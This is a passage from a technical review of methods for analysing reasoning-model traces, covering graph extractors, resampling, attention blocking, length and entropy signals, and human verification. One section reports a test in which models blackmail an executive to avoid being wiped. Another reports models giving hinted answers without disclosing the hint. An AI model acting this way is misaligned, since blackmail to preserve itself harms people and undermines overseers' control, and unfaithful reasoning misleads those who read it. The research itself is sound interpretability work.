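| Hide "background information" | 64.2% |
| Hide "observation" | 65.8% |
| Hide "repetition" | 67.5% |
| Hide "meta-reflection" | 67.6% |
| Replace all labels with a constant | 66.1% |
| Remove link strengths | 68.6% |
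| Remove the nodes' link counts | 66.4% |
| Remove the nodes' positions | 68.3% |

Hiding the "inference" label lowered the score by 7.5 points, but hiding all the labels at once, which removes more information, lowered it by only 4.4. The larger drop therefore may not show that "inference" is the most useful label. Hiding one label may not remove any information, because its links stay in the graph with a neutral value. If no other links have that value, the GNN can still distinguish them.

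Hiding the "repetition" label gave a stranger result: accuracy fell by 3.0 points, which is more than the graph's lead over the tree. The program has already merged segments that repeat each other, so no repetition links should remain between different nodes. Hiding the label should therefore make almost no difference, unless the GNN also receives links from a merged node to itself.

Every change lowered accuracy, which could mean that all the inputs help, that the full version had a lucky result on these splits, or that its design had been tuned to them.

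### The other two models

Across the models, the graph was up to 2.5 points more accurate than LCoT2Tree and up to 7.8 points more accurate than length. Banfi and colleagues also tested whether a GNN trained on one model's traces works on another's. They measured this with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong traces, because the proportion of right answers differed between models.

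| CoT2Graph trained on | Tested on DeepSeek-7B | Tested on DeepSeek-14B | Tested on MiMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| MiMo | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

LCoT2Tree scored 59.4, 56.1 and 42.9 when trained and tested on the same model. The graph's largest lead, 8.6 points on MiMo, is less impressive because the tree apparently did worse than a coin flip there, and the graph did only slightly better than one. A coin flip would score between 45 and 50 unless fewer than a fifth of the traces had the less common outcome.

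Training on MiMo and testing on DeepSeek-7B gave 60.7, while the reverse gave 50.0. Banfi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces richer structures, from which a GNN learns more general patterns. But MiMo's traces were hard to predict whichever model's traces the GNN was trained on. Training on the other model's traces instead of the tested model's own lowered the score by 1.3 points in one direction and 1.5 in the other, so transfer was about equally good both ways.

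The main comparison has no baseline that always predicts the more common outcome, but the F1 scores help estimate how common that outcome was. If DeepSeek-7B's F1 score of 62.0 comes from the same test sets as the 70.5 percent accuracy, the more common outcome must have made up at least 59 percent of the traces. The share could have been higher, so it isn't clear by how much any of the predictors beat that baseline.

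### Errors inside a step

A separate GNN classified individual steps. GPT-5 Mini produced its training labels from the trace and the expected solution. On DeepSeek-14B's GPQA traces, the GNN correctly labelled 66.5 percent of the redundant steps, but it also labelled 34.8 percent of the relevant steps as redundant. It never predicted the third label, "irrelevant".

Banfi and colleagues found that structure did not reveal hallucinated steps, which they define as steps with an internal error such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim.

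We should expect this from a predictor that receives no text. Suppose the model had miscopied step 2 of the trace above as xy=42 and continued in the same way. If Llama assigned the same links, the GNN would receive the same input. It can learn that traces with a certain shape often end in wrong answers, but it cannot check the arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues had found whole traces whose structure looked sound but whose answer was wrong.

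### Why adding the text made things worse

Banfi and colleagues also gave the GNN the text by adding to each node a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. Accuracy fell from 70.5 to 64.8 percent, slightly below the accuracy achieved with length alone.

The text is unlikely to be the problem, because a good enough predictor could ignore it. The GNN had fewer than 400 training traces after some were set aside for validation. Each node previously had six numbers, but embeddings usually contain hundreds, so the GNN could easily learn coincidences in the training traces. The embeddings may also have been poorly suited to the task. In earlier segmentation trials, Banfi and colleagues found that similarity between embeddings often reflected sentence length and stock phrases more than the reasoning. One wrong digit in a long segment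 may also barely change the segment's embedding.

Text and structure can work well together when there is more data. In *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations*, Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) used 56,783 traces, about 17,500 of them at least partly annotated. They trained two kinds of predictor to forecast whether the next segment would continue the current activity, switch to another or end the trace. The structural inputs were labels for local events, such as a failed attempt, and for longer spans of activity, such as derivation or verification.

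Adding these labels to the text improved the forecasts in 70 of 76 groups of traces for one predictor and 74 of 76 for the other. Most of the gain came from the spans.

This is an easier test for structure than predicting correctness. The activities being forecast belong to the same annotation scheme as the inputs, so knowing the current activity helps. The labels also don't link each segment to the ones it builds on, so they are closer to a flat sequence than to a graph. Still, the result makes a small training set a more plausible explanation for the drop in CoT2Graph's accuracy than a conflict between text and structure.

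### Early planning and overloaded synthesis

Banfi and colleagues used GNNExplainer, as Jiang and colleagues had, to see what the GNN relied on. When the GNN correctly identified a right answer, the most important nodes were in the first 20 to 25 percent of the trace. These nodes mostly restated the problem, divided it into parts and chose a strategy. When the GNN correctly identified a wrong answer, the most important nodes were closer to the middle, and nodes with many incoming links mattered more. Banfi and colleagues call these synthesis steps, because they combine several earlier lines of reasoning, and associate overloaded ones with failure.

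Position accounts for some of this pattern. All links initially run forward, so early nodes have more opportunities for outgoing links and late nodes have more for incoming ones. Longer traces offer more of both, and incorrect traces were typically longer, so a synthesis step with many incoming links may partly reflect length. The analysis also covers only predictions that the GNN got right, which excludes traces with early planning that still failed.

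As Banfi and colleagues acknowledge, these explanations describe the GNN classifier, not the reasoning model, so they don't show that telling a model to plan more would help. The explanations may also be wrong about the classifier. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) found in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that existing methods that explain a GNN's prediction by selecting part of the graph were not faithful to the GNN.

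### How much of a trace is wasted?

Banfi and colleagues also used the graphs to estimate how many steps a trace could do without. They start with the number of steps in the trace, L_CoT. Merging repeated steps reduces it to L_loops, and following an efficient path through the graph reduces it to L_path. This gives two kinds of loss:

verification or exploration = (L_CoT − L_loops) / L_CoT

path inefficiency = (L_loops − L_path) / L_CoT

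The seven-step trace above has L_CoT = 7. Merging steps 3 and 7 leaves six steps. If GPT-5 Mini labels step 4 redundant, the path has five steps, so merging and redundancy each account for a loss of 1/7, or about 14 percent.

On GPQA, verification or exploration accounted for 6.6 percent of steps and path inefficiency for 49.0 percent, averaged over the three models. In the longest third of traces, the figures were 19.2 and 72.6 percent. Banfi and colleagues conclude that most redundancy in long traces comes from poor structure rather than useful checking.

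The measurements don't support that conclusion well. To find the efficient path, the program deletes every step that GPT-5 Mini judged redundant or irrelevant, then visits each remaining node once. "Path inefficiency" is therefore the share of steps the program deletes, and it doesn't depend on whether the trace's steps were in a good order.

Whether repetition counts as useful or wasteful also depends on which language model detected it. Step 4 of the example repeats step 2 in different words. If Llama had labelled the pair as repetition, the program would have merged the two steps, raising verification to 2/7 and reducing inefficiency to zero. Nobody tested whether the repeated steps that count as verification were useful.

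For DeepSeek-7B's longest traces, the two losses were 20.4 and 78.5 percent, which leaves about 1 percent of the steps. It's hard to believe a model could answer a graduate-level science question using only one in 100 of its steps, so GPT-5 Mini probably labeled too many steps in long traces "redundant".

The program also counts skipped steps. When a loop leaves it with no node whose prerequisites it has visited, it removes the weakest link and records a skip. Hallucinated steps had about 7 percent more skips than correct ones, which Banfi and colleagues interpret as a link between errors and missing prerequisites. But in the seven-step trace, the program would record a skip only because the model checked its answer and then repeated it, even though the model left nothing out.

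### Choosing among five answers

For best-of-N selection, Banfi and colleagues sampled five answers from DeepSeek-7B to each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions. They kept 30 percent of the questions for testing.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the five answers | 43.2% |
| Process reward model | 47.1% |
| Outcome reward model | 50.8% |
| CoT2Graph | 54.5% |
| CoT2Graph with token entropy | 56.1% |
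| Perfect selection | 68.3% |

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each next token, and a low average is a sign of confidence. It correlated only weakly with the graph's scores (−0.16), so the two might complement each other. The graph's scores had correlations above 0.4 with the reward models' scores and with scores based on length.

The graph scored 11.3 points above the average answer, a gain large enough to take seriously even with 180 test questions. The smaller differences are much less certain. Adding entropy gained 1.6 points, or about three questions, and the graph beat the best method without a graph by 2.9 points, or about five questions.

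Banfi and colleagues did not include a majority vote, which would be easy to take on multiple-choice questions and needs no graphs. At the speed measured on GPQA, labelling the links in five traces would take more than 11 minutes per question.

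## Thought Anchors: links between sentences measured by experiment

In LCoT2Tree, ReasoningFlow and CoT2Graph, a language model reads the text and decides which segments are linked. Bogdan and colleagues instead replace or hide one sentence and measure how the rest of the trace changes. They call the most influential sentences "thought anchors". Feng and colleagues did something similar, but they removed failed branches rather than single sentences.

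"Thought Anchors" used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 10 MATH questions that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each question. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. The most common were calculations (33 percent), recalled facts (20 percent), plans (16 percent) and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking (14 percent).

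### Resampling from a sentence

To measure the importance of sentence i, the model writes 100 continuations from a partial trace that includes the sentence. It writes another 100 from a partial trace that stops just before it, so that it has to write a new sentence i. The two sets of final answers are then compared using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. P is the distribution of answers without the original sentence and Q is the distribution with it. The divergence is zero if they are identical, and large if P often produces answers that are rare under Q.

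Take segment 4 of the rectangle trace, the failed guess of 7 and 3, with made-up results:

| | Answer 6 | Answer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 4 kept | 90 | 10 |
| Segment 4 rewritten | 60 | 40 |
| – new segment similar to the old one | 45 | 5 |
| – new segment different | 15 | 35 |

The resampling importance is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. But half the new segments repeat the guess of 7 and 3, so they show little about what happens without that guess. Bogdan and colleagues therefore prefer "counterfactual importance", which uses only replacements whose embeddings differ enough from the original's. The counterfactual importance here is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. The failed guess would matter a lot, even though no later segment in the text builds on it.

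*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that the score doesn't show whether a segment helped or hurt. If keeping the segment had lowered the share of correct answers from 40 to 10 percent, the resampling importance would still be 0.31. Resampling can also miss necessary steps. A strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from any point in the trace, which makes every step look unimportant. The estimate of counterfactual importance is also very noisy if fewer than about ten of the replacements differ from the original.

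### Plans and doubts mattered more than calculations

Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest.

The two results are compatible. Once the model has written a plan to convert a number to decimal, resampling the next sentence will probably still lead to the conversion. The calculation may be essential to the answer, but the plan determined that it would happen.

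One example is a trace in which the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20 bits, from five digits at four bits each. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model suggests calculating the decimal value instead. It gets 419,430, which needs 19 bits, then notices the conflict with its first answer and eventually works out the reason.

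Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences the model wrote in its place. Two led to the right answer, including one that also proposed converting to decimal. One that led to a wrong answer began by writing the first digit as 0110, including the leading zero. In a summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar say that reading a trace often isn't enough to identify its most important sentences.

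Resampling can also measure the influence of one sentence on another. The score is the probability that a sentence like the later one appears when the earlier one is kept, minus the probability when it is replaced. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a particular recheck by 0.32. A sentence that totalled the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the 4s by 0.22. A graph of the text has no obvious way to show the second effect, because the graph would have to link a sentence to one that the sentence made less likely.

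### Examining attention and blocking it

When a language model computes the next token, components called attention heads set how much weight each earlier token gets. Most heads spread their attention widely, but Bogdan and colleagues found some, which they call "receiver heads", that concentrated it on a few sentences. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks.

Thought Anchors tested whether these heads matter by disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads and running it on 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64 percent to 28 percent when the disabled heads were receiver heads, and to 37 percent when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the accuracies were 49 and 53 percent respectively, a difference well within the uncertainty.

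A sentence can attract attention without having much effect. The correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its average effect on later sentences, measured by resampling, was only 0.22. Position also distorts the attention scores, because a sentence late in the trace shares attention with more earlier sentences.

The third method, which is closer to an experiment, blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, while the model processes the original trace again. At each later token, it measures the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. The score for a pair of sentences is the average logarithm of these divergences over the tokens of the later sentence.

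Blocking leaves the words of the trace fixed, so it mostly measures direct influence, whereas resampling also includes influence that passes through the sentences in between. In the base-16 trace, blocking showed a link from sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer of 20 bits, to sentence 66, where it suggests that leading zeros explain the discrepancy.

Scores from blocking and resampling had an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation is evidence that both methods measure something real, but at 0.20 they often give different results about which links are strong. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that doesn't occur in normal use, which may have effects of its own.

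### Ideas that come back after removal

A model may restate a removed idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again from any point where a similar sentence reappears. They define "resilience" as the number of rounds before the idea stops reappearing. They also recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

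They applied this to a test scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly affected the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Counterfactual importance, a simpler measure, had differed little between sentence types.

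The result for plans follows partly from how it was measured. Continuations in which a plan to blackmail someone never reappears are bound to contain less blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. Macar and colleagues filter on what the model writes later, so the continuations they select may differ in other ways too. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily carry out the blackmail without mentioning its own survival.

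They also compared ways of inserting a sentence, such as one expressing doubt. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that the model itself produced at that point changed the outcome much more than handwritten sentences or sentences copied from other traces, which had little effect. This suggests that experiments with artificial edits can underestimate how much the text affects the outcome.

On mathematics problems, by contrast, the model carried on as before after 32 percent of the inserted sentences it had generated itself, but after only 9 percent of the handwritten ones.

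Another experiment examined how a hint influences reasoning that never mentions it. A model answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts included a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". Macar and colleagues chose 40 traces that gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from increasingly long portions of each trace. As the portions got longer, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

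Some rise was inevitable, since including more of any trace that ends in (B) will push the model towards (B). Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint contributed. The gradual rise is still a problem for any graph of the trace. If the hint made many small choices slightly more likely, an extractor would find no sentence that refers to it and no single link that accounts for its effect.

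### Scoring the sentences the model actually wrote

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It removes one unit at a time, which can be a sentence of the trace or of the question, and measures how much less probable each later unit becomes. It then fits a linear model to the results. In the basic version, without the optional penalty on large coefficients, this reduces to a subtraction:

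score(i → t) = L(t) − L(t without i),

where L is the average log probability of the tokens in unit t, given everything before it.

AttriCoT measures support for the tokens the model wrote, while the divergence that Bogdan and colleagues use also includes changes in the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the next token in the trace is "6", and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "6", 0.4 to "8" and 0.1 to "7". If removing a sentence swaps the probabilities of "8" and "7", the divergence is about 0.42, but the AttriCoT score is zero because "6" is as likely as before.

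Wei and colleagues tested both methods on four models and five datasets. They removed the units that each method ranked as most important for a later unit and measured how far the later unit's log probability fell. The basic version of AttriCoT beat attention-blocking-style scores in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, often by 10 to 20 percent. But AttriCoT was likely to do well, because this test measures almost the same quantity that it uses to rank the units.

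They also asked language models to rank the units by reading the text. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-oss-120B with a worked example scored 43 to 66 percent as high as AttriCoT. Even this much larger model was therefore poor at judging from the text which sentences had made a later sentence probable.

### Why measured influence doesn't match the text

Lee and colleagues found the mismatch between attention-blocking scores and ReasoningFlow's links in QwQ-32B's traces on both AIME and GPQA, and in those of the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B on the same two benchmarks. In each case, they treated the highest-scoring pairs of segments as predicted links and checked how many were in the graph. These predictions never did better than linking each segment to the ones just before it.

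One explanation is that the logic of the text can differ from the model's computation. A segment can follow logically from a premise while the model predicts its words from nearby phrasing or from the question. In the rectangle trace, blocking attention to xy=24 might have little effect because the problem statement also gives the area. The low score would then correctly show that the model could do without xy=24, even though the graph correctly links it to the successful guess.

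The measurement may also be too noisy for sentences that are far apart. Lee and colleagues cite work in which distance alone made such signals less reliable, which is consistent with blocking and resampling agreeing less for distant sentences. They also cite an experiment on synthetic logic problems in which a trained classifier recovered the correct links from a model's internal states. The model may therefore represent some of these relations in a way that attention blocking doesn't detect.

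The third possibility is that the graphs are wrong. To check, Lee and colleagues examined 30 pairs that had scores in the top 0.01 percent but no direct link in the graph. In seven, the missing link was an annotation error. The other 23 were either unconnected or connected only through other segments.

That makes annotation errors unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the check covered only pairs with a strong score and no link, so it doesn't show how many links with weak scores were mistakes. The 23 cases also include both unconnected pairs and pairs connected through another segment, which are a much milder disagreement.

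The comparison with nearby segments is harder to pass than it looks, because most links in the text are short and choosing the nearest segments works well. A more revealing test would compare linked and unlinked pairs that are the same distance apart. If the linked pairs still had higher scores, the measure would contain some information about the text's logic.

### Many traces of one question

Resampling shows that a trace is only one of many the model could have written. Macar and colleagues used resampling to study how Qwen3-8B assesses job applicants. They collected 500 traces for each version of an application, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces. For one CV, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points.

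Global analysis merges about 1,000 traces for one question into a shared graph. A program divides the traces into short pieces and groups those with the same meaning, and a language model decides borderline cases. Each group becomes a node, and each trace becomes a path through the graph. A link means only that one kind of step came directly after another in at least one trace, not that the second step built on the first or that the first influenced it.

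A coarser version groups whole stretches of text by strategy, using keywords that a language model suggests. For the base-16 question, it finds two main strategies, converting to decimal and counting four bits per digit. Many traces switch between them several times, often to check an answer.

On six short puzzles, the detailed graphs predicted how often a partial trace would lead to a correct answer about as well as Gemini 3 Pro did with 20 sample traces, but the predictions were still far from accurate. The graphs are also dense and hard to read, some groups contain unrelated steps, and each graph covers only one model and one question. It isn't clear that these are the right groupings for describing how a model reasons.

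### Cost and access

The methods differ enormously in cost. The table uses the average trace of 144 sentences from Bogdan and colleagues.

| Method | Model runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | About 14,400 new continuations | Ability to continue a partial trace |
| Repeated resampling | More, depending on how often ideas return | Same |
| Receiver heads | None after the original run | Attention weights |
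| Attention blocking | About 144 passes over the trace | Control of the model's attention |
| AttriCoT | One pass per unit of the question and trace | Log probabilities for a given text |
| Global analysis | About 1,000 full traces per question | Text only |

If the average continuation is half as long as the full trace, resampling a single trace generates about 30 million tokens, while attention blocking processes roughly 600,000 tokens and generates none. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that resampling is currently better suited to studying finished traces than to monitoring a model as it works.

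Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method because it doesn't use the model's internal states. But it needs the probability of every token in an edited trace, which a user who receives only the model's text can't calculate. Resampling doesn't need these probabilities, but the user must be able to see the full trace and make the model continue from the middle of it.

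## Methods and readers that work from the flat text

Resampling one trace can take tens of millions of tokens, and most extractors call a language model many times. Several methods need less computation and predict whether an answer is correct from the flat text, or from numbers the model computes while writing it. Experiments with human readers also help show when a diagram is worth drawing.

### The case for leaving the trace flat

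The flat text keeps every word in the order the model wrote it and needs no extractor. A method that processes the text in order can also start before the trace is finished, whereas LCoT2Tree needs the complete trace to write its sketch.

There is a mathematical argument too. Let X be the problem and its trace, G a graph that an extractor makes from X alone, and C whether the answer is correct. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, gives

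I(C; G) ≤ I(C; X).

A graph can't contain more information about correctness than the text it came from, but it can make that information easier to use, which matters when there are few training examples. In the CoT2Graph experiments, for instance, adding text to a small graph network made it less accurate. An extractor that can partly solve the problem may also do part of the prediction.

### Length as a sign of uncertainty

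Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested trace length with six reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5, on ten datasets, mostly of factual, medical and general-knowledge questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shorter traces rank higher, so if the correct traces have 200, 300 and 900 tokens and the incorrect ones 500 and 1,000, the correct trace ranks higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.83.

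On average, the AUROC of length came within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC of the model's stated confidence. Putting the two scores on the same scale and adding them beat either one alone in 110 of 120 combinations of 32-billion-parameter model, dataset and prompt. For one of these models, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.616 to 0.810 across datasets, averaging 0.728.

Devic and colleagues also compared questions that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult, and length still did better than chance within each difficulty level. But questions with the same rating can differ in difficulty for a particular model. Feng and colleagues made a stricter comparison, between traces of the same question, and it also favoured shorter traces for most models.

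Another possible cause is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so the model has an incentive to make wrong answers long. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that removes this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division can't be the whole explanation. But the gains were small, and one dataset, TriviaQA, accounted for almost half of the variant's gain.

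Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after training for reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for ordinary ones, and an ordinary model, Gemma-3-27B, had the highest value. To be useful, length may only need a task where the amount of working varies a lot. Length also transferred poorly, with an AUROC 0.079 to 0.220 lower outside the original domain.

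### Uncertainty at each token

Length treats all tokens alike, but a model is much less certain at some points than at others. If p(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v).

Two equally likely options give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99 to 1 split gives 0.06. Forking tokens are those that tend to appear where entropy is high, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". At these points the text could easily have gone another way, but a tree of the finished trace shows only the branches the model wrote.

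For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 highest-entropy tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, barely better than length. The median correlation between this count and length was above 0.8 across datasets. Counting a single word did nearly as well as length, at 0.724, but Devic and colleagues picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results. Once someone has made the list of tokens, counting them requires only the text.

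*SELFDOUBT* instead uses as its main signal the ratio of phrases expressing doubt to phrases marking explicit checks, on the idea that a doubt matters less if the model follows it up.

Researchers with access to the probabilities can also track how uncertainty changes along the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes each trace by the shape of its uncertainty curve, including the curve's slope and how close it is to a straight line. Across five models on grade-school mathematics and simple logic problems, these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

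How a method combines token values can matter as much as the values themselves. The probability of a whole trace tends to fall as the trace gets longer, but an average over its tokens has no built-in tendency to do so. When *U-Space* tested traces lengthened without new information, two uncertainty measures moved in opposite directions because they combined the token values differently.

### ReasonOps: recurring moves without links

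In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) divide traces into segments based on how sentences begin. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks and looked at the first three words of each sentence, ignoring numbers and symbols. An opening counts as a "pivot" if it appears in at least 100 traces and three datasets and contains only common words. Each pivot starts a new segment, which runs until the next pivot.

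A program then groups the 5,464 pivots by meaning, which gives seven "operators":

| Operator | Typical openings | What the segment does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | Starts a new activity |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | Returns to given facts |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | States a requirement |
| Inferring | "so the answer" | Draws a conclusion |
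| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | Considers a possibility |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Raises a complication |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible mistake |

Nobody labels traces by hand, but the method relies partly on outside judgement. Lee, Queen and Zou chose seven groups because that number gave the best agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three language models then assigned 350 segments to the operators with 70 to 76 percent accuracy, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

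The result is still a flat sequence, with labels showing that the model backtracked but not where it went back to. Labelling a new trace takes less than a millisecond, while labelling the links for CoT2Graph took more than two minutes per trace.

If an extractor starts a branch at every word like "Wait", most of its branches will be small corrections. Claude judged 1,294 backtracking segments from GPQA traces and found that 85.4 percent rechecked a single calculation or claim, while only 1.6 percent abandoned the current strategy.

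Lee, Queen and Zou trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the sequence of operators. They calculated the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so recognising a hard problem doesn't raise the score.

| Share of the trace available | All six benchmarks | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.605 | 0.645 |
| 50% | 0.664 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 0.701 | 0.801 |

Length scored 0.551 at best. A separate predictor that also used the wording of the pivots scored 0.701, the same as the network that used only the operators. The average excludes two of the eight benchmarks, one because the operators were close to useless there. The halfway results come from cutting finished traces in half, but a user watching a model work doesn't know when it is halfway through.

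A larger concern is that the traces for each problem came from different models. Suppose one model solves 80 percent of problems and another solves 40 percent, independently. When only one of them succeeds, it is the stronger model six times out of seven. A predictor could therefore do well by recognising the stronger model's style. ReasonOps makes this plausible, because a classifier using the operators and the wording of the pivots was 80 percent accurate at identifying which of the 12 models wrote a trace. None of the baselines uses the model's identity alone, so it's unclear how much of the 0.701 reflects the quality of the reasoning.

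Mixing models also puts length at a disadvantage as a predictor, because some models write longer traces than others whether or not they are right. On MATH, the length-based predictor scored 0.407, worse than guessing. It had presumably learned that long traces tend to be wrong, but on any one problem the longer traces often came from stronger models.

Doubt seems to be a sign of error on easy problems, but not clearly on hard ones. On problems that most models solved, the first four operators in the table were more common than the other three by 44 percentage points in correct traces and by only 8 points in incorrect ones. On problems that few models solved, the gap was 30 points in correct traces and 35 in incorrect ones, a difference small enough to be chance. A rule that treats every expression of doubt as a bad sign would therefore work poorly on hard problems.

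### Paths through the model's internal states

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers. Treating each list as a point in a high-dimensional space turns a trace into a path. The path follows the written order and can be computed without labels for how the steps relate.

Sun, Dong and colleagues found in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that successive steps of mathematical solutions occupied different regions of this space. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths at first and separated late. A predictor using these paths reached an AUROC of up to 0.87 before the answer was complete, about the same as the average AUROC for length on MATH-500. The models, tasks and comparisons differ, so the figures don't show which signal works better.

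The regions already existed in models without reasoning training. Training mainly made the paths move sooner towards the regions associated with finishing. Sun and colleagues also used typical successful paths to correct a model's reasoning in progress, which someone with only the text can't do.

### How the chance of success changes

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measure a trace's progress directly. They stop it at some point, have the model finish it 128 times, and count how many of the answers are correct. If c is the part of the trace written so far and x is the problem, its potential is

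pot(c; x) = P(correct answer | x, c).

Repeating this at 20 points gives a curve. For the rectangle trace, with made-up numbers, it might look like this:

| Trace stopped after | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The two equations | 70% |
| 5 and 5 fails | 62% |
| 7 and 3 fails | 85% |
| 6 and 4 works | 99% |

The tree shows two failed branches with the same shape and doesn't indicate that one hurt and the other helped. The curve shows this difference, though the resampling scores in *Thought Anchors* would not. However, the curve would not show that both guesses started from the same pair of equations, or which earlier steps the successful guess used.

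In one of Bachmann and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-7B tries an inequality that doesn't solve the problem, and its chance of success drops sharply. That chance rises when the model identifies a symmetry and then finds the root of an equation. The last large rise comes from simple arithmetic, which the model often gets wrong but which might appear in a tree as a single ordinary node.

Bachmann and colleagues calculated curves of the chance of success for correct traces on AIME 2024, leaving out problems the model always solved. An "insight" is a rise of at least 40 percentage points between neighbouring measurements, and a "tangent" is a fall of at least 30 points over any distance. In a "late spike", the chance is still below 5 percent just before the end. A "steady" curve never falls by more than 10 points in one step.

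| Model | Tangent | Insight | Steady | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 41% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 36% | 36% | 0% |

Late spikes often come from lucky guesses. In one trace, the model writes at length without making progress, then gives a correct answer unrelated to its working. A tree of that trace could look sensible.

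The table doesn't clearly support Bachmann and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models go on more tangents. Llama-3.1-70B, an ordinary model, had about as many tangents as Qwen3-0.6B and more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B. Sampling noise may also make some steady curves look unsteady. If the true chance stays at 50 percent, the estimate will drop by more than 10 points from one step to the next about once in every 18 steps, so a flat curve with 19 steps would show about one false drop. The larger changes that count as insights and tangents are much less likely to be noise.

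Bachmann and colleagues also prove that the average curve for correct traces never falls. This follows from selecting only traces that ended correctly, and would be true even if the model were guessing. If wrong traces were included, the average would stay flat, because finishing a partial trace that the model wrote itself is equivalent to sampling a complete one.

These curves are more useful for research than for checking answers, because drawing one requires the correct answer. They also take many tokens to produce, about 13 million for a 20-point curve of a 10,000-token trace. But partial traces can have a practical use. Giving the small Qwen3-0.6B the first 20 percent of a trace from Qwen3-32B noticeably raised its accuracy on AIME 2025.

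### Can people find errors more easily in a diagram?

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled experiment here, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who each checked ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in one of four formats. The interactive formats placed the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers, gave each variable its own colour and let students move through the steps with buttons.

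| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

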